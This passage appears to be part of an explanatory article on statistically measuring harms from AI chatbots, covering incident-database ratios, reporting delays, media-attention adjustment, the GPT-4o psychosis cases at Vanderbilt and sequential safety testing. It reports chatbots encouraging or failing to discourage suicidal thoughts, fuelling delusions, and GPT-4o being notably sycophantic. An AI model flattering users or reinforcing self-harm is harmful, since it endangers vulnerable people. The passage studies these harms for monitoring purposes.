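Even with a sensible comparison set, the database would lack most of the ordinary complaints that the method depends on. People report nausea from semaglutide by the thousand, which fills the "other harms" column, but hardly anyone contacts a journalist because a chatbot recommended the wrong stain remover. If the database includes only shocking stories, the ratios will mainly reflect which of them journalists associate with which company.

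### What existing databases could show

An analyst could still make a rough attempt with the AI Incident Database by keeping only incidents that involve chatbots, then counting how many name each product and how many describe each type of harm. The analyst should count incidents rather than news reports, because a ratio based on reports would measure media coverage. The counts would be as small as the dozen entries on suicide and self-harm that Mengesha and colleagues found for 2025, so the analyst would need to apply shrinkage and should expect wide ranges.

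ChatGPT's dominance would distort the results even in a much larger database. Here is an invented one with 1,000 chatbot incidents, 900 of which name ChatGPT:

| | Delusions | All incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 180 | 900 | 20% |
| Other chatbots | 10 | 100 | 10% |

The PRR is 2.0, with a 95% range of 1.1 to 3.7. But ChatGPT's expected number of delusion incidents is 90% of 190, or 171, so the IC is only log₂(180 ÷ 171), or 0.07. The IC is low because it compares ChatGPT with an average made up mostly of ChatGPT reports. Even if all 190 delusion incidents named ChatGPT, the IC would be only 0.15. Without shrinkage, the IC for a product that accounts for a share s of all reports can never exceed log₂(1 ÷ s).

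The PRR avoids this ceiling by leaving ChatGPT out of the comparison group, but it depends heavily on the 10 delusion incidents that involve other chatbots. Many people call any chatbot "ChatGPT." If the reports of 5 of those 10 incidents had wrongly named ChatGPT, the PRR would rise from 2.0 to 3.9.

Smaller chatbots have the opposite problem. Suppose one of them accounts for 50 of the 100 incidents that don't involve ChatGPT and 7 of the 10 delusions among them, so that delusions make up 14% of its incidents. Compared with everything else in the database, its PRR is 0.7, because ChatGPT's 180 delusions mask the signal. Without ChatGPT the PRR is 2.3, though with only 10 delusions in total, chance could easily explain the difference. An analyst should calculate both figures and read the underlying cases if either is high.

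### Proposals for monitoring AI like a drug

In 2021, the physician Peter Embí proposed monitoring medical AI the way drugs are monitored and called this "algorithmovigilance," after pharmacovigilance. In *Enabling Effectiveness, Safety, and Equity via Algorithmovigilance* (2024), he defines it as the scientific work of evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. One reason for it is that an algorithm's performance can change when a hospital uses it on different data (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Algorithmovigilance*).

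CRESS's *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* summarizes an article that adapts five principles of drug monitoring to medical AI. Clinical Leader (2026) extends the idea to language models that draft discharge summaries and messages to patients. It notes that doctors may find plausible errors hard to spot and that even a low error rate can cause a lot of harm when the models are widely used. It recommends combining regulators' requirements, hospitals' own oversight and real-time monitoring in one system.

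These proposals concern AI in health care, where monitoring is much easier. A hospital can record which version of a program it used, on which patient, and what happened next, so it can calculate actual rates and has less need for disproportionality analysis. When someone at home asks ChatGPT about chest pain, OpenAI has the question, but the outcome, if anyone records it, is in a hospital's records. Algorithmovigilance for consumer chatbots would have to link the two.

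Abraham and colleagues borrow from public health instead of drug safety, but their model's weak results for self-driving cars are a reason for caution about automated monitoring based on either approach. They had even less data for deepfakes. They estimated exposure from the number of people who had bookmarked the software on the code-sharing site GitHub, and publicity from Google searches.

A monitoring system also has to control how others use its findings. Abraham and colleagues describe a post on the AI Incident Database's blog stating that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model." Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale, citing a "study."

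## Deciding whether harms are rising

News stories about AI harm often say that it is growing. To check such a claim, an analyst can write the identity from the start, R = T × (b + x) × q, for two periods and divide one by the other. With r for the total rate of harm, b + x:

R₂ ÷ R₁ = (T₂ ÷ T₁) × (r₂ ÷ r₁) × (q₂ ÷ q₁)

The growth factor for reports is the product of the growth factors for exposure, harm per exposure and the reporting fraction. If reports rise sixfold while exposure triples and the reporting fraction grows by 60%, harm per exposure has risen by 25%, because 3 × 1.25 × 1.6 = 6.

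"Harm is rising" can mean that more people are being harmed (T × r) or that each use has become more dangerous (r). In this example, T × r has grown 3.75-fold but r only 1.25-fold. A hospital planning for more patients needs the first figure, and a company deciding whether its new model is safer needs the second. If the background rate, b, went up, even a rise in r may have nothing to do with AI.

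### What the incident counts leave open

News coverage most often repeats the figures in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which says the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* also gives the OECD monitor's monthly counts, which reached 435 at the start of 2026 and had averaged more than 300 in recent months. The AI Incident Database has continued to grow, from about 1,200 incidents in October 2025 to 1,460 the following spring. By September 2026, the newest entry on its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was number 1697, though entry numbers can be higher than the total.

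That entry is about a California police officer who used license-plate readers to track a woman he was seeing. Like most of the other entries, it has nothing to do with advice. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that the trend differs by type of harm. Incidents of malicious use, such as scams, have grown eightfold since 2022. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while the category that includes chatbot delusions rose.

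Exposure grew too. ChatGPT's weekly users averaged roughly 220 million in 2024 and 575 million in 2025, if we interpolate between the figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. That 160% growth is about three times the 55% growth in incidents. If every incident had involved ChatGPT, incidents per user would have fallen by about 40%. Most incidents didn't involve ChatGPT, so we can't conclude that chatbots became safer, but the rise in incidents alone doesn't show that they became more harmful either.

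Publicity can also raise incident counts. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that the increase partly reflects more media scrutiny of AI. The OECD notes on its monitor's home page that incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That comparison adjusts for journalists' interest in AI, not for how much people use it. If stories about AI funding and new models triple while incidents double, the incident share falls by a third even if AI is no safer to use.

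### Chatbots and self-harm, 2024 to 2025

Mengesha and colleagues made the most careful attempt so far to separate these factors for harm from AI advice. They begin with a monitoring question, abbreviated SORT, in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject at risk, O is the opportunity that exposes the subject to that risk, R is the risk event to count, and T is the timeframe.

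Their main example asks about conversations between US users and chatbots in which the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In how many of these, per calendar year, does the chatbot encourage the thoughts or fail to discourage them? The answer for two consecutive years goes into one of four categories:

| | Exposure growing | Exposure shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
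| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence can't support either trend, the answer is "Unclassifiable".

No source counts such conversations directly, so the researchers estimated the number. They took their monthly figures for US chatbot users and assumed that 0.15% of those users have a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate for ChatGPT. They then multiplied the result by the share of undesired responses in OpenAI's tests of whichever model was ChatGPT's default at the time.

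| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Failed responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Failed responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The paper prints the last calculation inverted, as 3/1.7, but the answer is about right. Exposure grew and harm per exposure fell, so the category is Mitigating, even though the number of failed responses rose by two-thirds.

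To express their uncertainty, they assumed with 95% confidence that each harm estimate was within a factor of 2 of the true value and each exposure estimate within a factor of 1.5. They drew random values from those ranges many times and classified each draw. The result was Mitigating in 58.6% of draws, Unclassifiable in 31.6% and Escalating in 9.8%.

Among the draws that received a direction, Mitigating led by six to one. That lead depends on the factors of 2 and 1.5, which are rough guesses. If the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of 5, the lead would shrink to a little over two to one.

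### How far to trust the fall

The draws also treat the harm and exposure estimates as independent, although the researchers calculated one from the other. A constant error in their user count therefore cancels when we divide harm by exposure, leaving the share of failed responses. For that share, they used 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. User numbers affect only how much weight each month gets, so the finding that harm per exposure fell to 0.55 of its earlier level comes from a weighted average of OpenAI's test scores.

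Those scores come from deliberately difficult conversations, which OpenAI warns don't represent average traffic, so the 2.4 million and 4 million are probably far too high. They may also be too high by different factors, which would distort the trend. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of ordinary conversations, and their failures are unrelated. If a company builds a test entirely from the older model's failures, the older model will fail 100% of the test and the newer one about 10%, although neither is safer. OpenAI has built at least one of its tests from cases its models were getting wrong, so this could explain some of the drop from 60% to 8%.

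Independent testing gives the claim only partial support. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* tested three versions of ChatGPT in late August 2025 on 158 prompts, half of them with psychotic content. Clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version had written them. All three versions often replied inappropriately or only partly appropriately to the psychotic prompts, and their ranges overlapped, according to JAMA Network. GPT-5 did better than the free version, which most people use. The prompts were about psychosis rather than suicide, and the test came before OpenAI's October update, so the results don't contradict the 8%. But they are a reason to doubt the estimate's assumption that an improvement in the newest model reaches every user on the day of release.

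Comparing whole years also hides differences between months, so the next table applies the same assumptions to three separate months. The number of users for July 2025 is interpolated.

| | US weekly users | Relevant conversations a week | Failed | Failed responses a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34 million | 51,000 | 60% | 31,000 |
| July 2025 | 160 million | 240,000 | 60% | 144,000 |
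| December 2025 | 243 million | 365,000 | 8% | 29,000 |

If the inputs are right, failed responses more than quadrupled by July 2025 and then fell by four-fifths, ending slightly below where they began. An analyst could honestly report that they rose (comparing 2024 with 2025), fell (July with December) or hardly changed (the first month with the last). Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier labels a spike and reversal within a period as steady change.

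The number of people hurt could also change differently from the number of failed responses, for example if more of the people asking were in immediate danger. The individual cases in the incident databases are closer to a measure of people hurt. The AI Incident Database had two for 2024 and six for 2025, and the OECD monitor had one for 2024 and three for 2025.

Both counts tripled, as did the estimated number of conversations, which would mean that harm per conversation did not change. But with only two cases in the first period and six in the second, the 95% range for the later rate runs from about a fifth of the earlier rate to ten times it, and that range does not account for any growth in press interest. The increase that Anthropic found in its Claude logs suggests that harm per conversation is rising, though it concerned distorted beliefs and decisions, not self-harm. I don't think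 any of this is strong evidence of improvement.

### Correcting for reporting delay

Counts for recent months are nearly always too low, because many events haven't yet reached the database. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database keeps updating its figures, even for past years. Abraham and colleagues correct for this with nowcasting, which scales up recent counts according to how long reports usually take:

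estimated events = events reported so far ÷ share normally reported by now

For self-driving cars, they fitted a log-normal distribution to the delays, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. Their values imply that the median delay is about 17 days but that some events take more than a year to appear.

| Time since the event | Share reported | Estimated events if 10 are on record |
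|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 59% | 17 |
| 90 days | 74% | 14 |
| 1 year | 88% | 11 |

The correction for reporting delays assumes that those delays stay the same. If a famous lawsuit led people to report sooner, so that 80% of events were on record after 30 days instead of 59%, still dividing by 59% would overestimate recent harm by more than a third. With chatbots, underestimating recent harm is probably the more common mistake, because families may need months to find the transcripts and a lawyer. An apparent fall over the latest half-year is therefore very weak evidence that harm has fallen.

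### Correcting for media attention

Deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of people, were the second case that Abraham and colleagues studied. Delay hardly matters there, because since 2021 the median has been one day. Publicity matters more, so they fitted a model of this form to 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025:

ln(expected incidents) = ln(exposure) + a + c × media attention

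The researchers use monthly Google searches for "deepfake" to measure attention, and bookmarks of eight deepfake programs on GitHub as a proxy for exposure. They then choose the values of a and c that best fit the data. If a month has more incidents than its exposure and attention predict, they treat the surplus as a sign of higher underlying risk. An algorithm then searches for dates on which the surplus moved to a new level.

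Raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. The adjusted series jumped in March 2022, about a year earlier, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The result held when the researchers changed how quickly old bookmarks lose value and how sensitive the algorithm is to breaks.

The researchers found the break afterwards, with data up to 2025, so nobody received a year's warning. The finding depends on a period with very few incidents, and they never tried a different measure of exposure. Their label for the period since March 2022 is also a matter of judgment. Their full six-phase scheme classifies it as "Endemic Mitigated", but they call it "Endemic Unmitigated" because nothing has been shown to reduce the risk. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that the trend in deepfake scams could not be classified.

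Adjusting for publicity can also remove real harm. Suppose an update to a chatbot doubles the number of delusions, and newspapers publish twice as many stories as a result. Because reports and attention rise together, the model may attribute the whole increase to attention. To avoid this, an analyst needs a source that doesn't depend on the news, such as hospital records searched in the same way every year. Such a source would also help where the adjustment is weakest. This was the case for self-driving cars, whose incident counts barely tracked the official collision records.

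### Did GPT-4o cause a rise at Vanderbilt?

Some claims about trends blame a particular product. Psychiatric News reports that 24 of Vanderbilt's 28 cases of AI psychosis came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model. To tell whether GPT-4o contributed, we first need to know how many cases would have come after that date anyway.

The study covered December 1, 2022 to April 15, 2026, a total of 1,231 days. Of those, 702 days, or 57%, came after the release of GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. If the number of chatbot users had been constant, we would expect 16 of the 28 cases to fall after the release, and chance would produce 24 or more about once in 800 tries.

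But the number of users grew a lot during the study. Suppose ChatGPT's weekly users rose steadily from zero at the start to 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025, 850 million in December 2025 and a little over 900 million by the end. Then 88% of the person-time came after GPT-4o's release.

| Assumption | Exposure after GPT-4o's release | Expected cases, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
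| Constant number of users | 57% | 16 |
| Users grew as ChatGPT's did | 88% | 25 |
| **Observed** | | **24** |

If the risk per user had stayed constant, we would expect 25 cases after the release, and there were 24. Growth in use therefore accounts for the increase without any added risk from the model. Vanderbilt's patients may have taken up chatbots faster or more slowly than people worldwide, but psychiatrists also became more likely to ask about chatbots, which would put even more of the recorded cases in the later period.

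Only four cases came before GPT-4o's release, too few to rule out that the model increased the risk. The estimated rate per user after the release is 0.8 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range from 0.3 to 3.2, so the risk could have tripled.

The dividing line is also in the wrong place, because GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, and more than half of the person-time after GPT-4o's release came after that change. A better test would be to count how many of the 24 cases began while GPT-4o was the default. If the risk were constant, we would expect 10 or 11. A count of 18 would be real evidence against GPT-4o. The onset dates in the Human Line Project's accounts cluster in mid-2025, and they also need to be compared with the number of users at the time.

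### Checking the data every week

An analyst who waits years for complete data may find a danger too late, but one who checks repeatedly risks more false alarms. If a product is harmless and the analyst applies an ordinary 5% significance test at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which receives weekly data from electronic health records, deals with this by using the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the formula. With c for the cases observed so far and μ for the number expected from the background rate, the log-likelihood ratio is:

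LLR = c × ln(c ÷ μ) − (c − μ)

The LLR measures how much better a raised risk fits the data than no change in risk, and it is set to zero if c is below μ. Monitoring stops with a signal as soon as the LLR reaches a critical value, or ends without a signal if μ first reaches a limit set in advance.

Suppose 8 cases were expected and 16 have occurred. The ratio is 16 ln 2 − 8, or about 3.09, which means that the data are about 22 times as likely if the risk has doubled as they are if it hasn't changed. Whether that is enough depends on the plan. These are some of the critical values that Kulldorff and Silva calculated to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%:

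| Monitoring ends when expected cases reach | Signal possible from the first case | At least 3 cases required | At least 6 cases required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.41 | **2.99** | **2.57** |
| 10 | 3.47 | **3.06** | **2.69** |
| 20 | 3.63 | 3.29 | **3.00** |
| 50 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 3.32 |

The 16 cases produce a signal only under the plans in bold. They aren't enough under the standard plan in the first column, even though a single test at the end would have given a p-value of 0.008, which most researchers would consider convincing. Longer monitoring needs a higher threshold because there are more opportunities for a false alarm by chance. Requiring a few cases before any signal lowers the threshold because it rules out alarms based on one or two early coincidences. Kulldorff and Silva suggest a minimum of three to six cases.

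An analyst who picked the plan after seeing the 16 cases could get either answer. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) explains that the critical value has to be fixed before monitoring starts.

MaxSPRT protects against chance, but not against a wrong background rate. If the true expected number were 10 instead of 8, the LLR would drop from 3.09 to 1.52, well below every value in the table. Even a small error matters more as cases accumulate. If an analyst expects 1,000 cases but a harmless product would have 1,100, the LLR will reach about 4.8, above the critical value of 4.32 for monitoring of that length. If the illness is common and the assumed background rate is slightly too low, a false alarm is almost certain eventually.

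The absence of a signal doesn't prove safety. If the true risk is 1.5 times the background and monitoring ends at 10 expected cases, the standard plan has only a 28% chance of detecting the increase. If monitoring ends at 100 expected cases, the chance is 98%. The test also looks only for increases, so it can't show that harms are falling.

A chatbot company could easily reach those numbers. Among a million users of a new model, we would expect about 266 first episodes of psychosis a year, or 20 in four weeks. A monitoring plan could end at 20 expected cases and require at least three observed cases before signaling an increase. If the model doubled the risk, this plan would have a 94% chance of detecting it, on average after about nine days' worth of cases. But diagnosis takes longer than that, and the company doesn't have the medical records it would need for those users.

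### When to say "rising", "falling" or "cannot tell"

An analyst rarely knows how much the reporting fraction changed, but can often set limits on it. Suppose exposure has tripled, and the reporting fraction has somewhere between stayed the same and quadrupled. The growth in reports then decides what the analyst can say:

| Reports have grown | Harm per exposure | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1-fold (they fell) | Falling | Falling |
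| 1- to 3-fold | Falling | Cannot tell |
| 3- to 4-fold | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| 4- to 12-fold | Cannot tell | Rising |
| More than 12-fold | Rising | Rising |

These limits need a margin for chance variation, especially when counts are small, and for error in the exposure estimate. They hold only if the case definition and the search stayed the same and late reports have had time to arrive.

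A claim that harms are rising is more convincing if a second source with different weaknesses agrees, such as hospital records alongside lawsuits, and if the increase remains after the analyst sorts cases by date of harm. To blame a particular model, the analyst should also find that the rate of harm per user rose when the model arrived and fell when it left. A claim that harms are falling requires evidence that people haven't just stopped reporting them, as they may well do once chatbot delusions are no longer news. It also requires a fall in injuries, or at least in failures in ordinary conversations, because better scores on a company's hardest test cases could come from changes in the test.

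An analyst can legitimately conclude that they cannot tell whether harms are rising. Mengesha and colleagues recommend abstaining if experts' plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100. The conclusion is more useful if the analyst also names the missing number that would settle the question. For self-harm conversations, that number is the share of failed responses in a random sample of real conversations, graded every quarter using the same set of clinicians' rules. OpenAI and its competitors already have the conversations needed to measure it.
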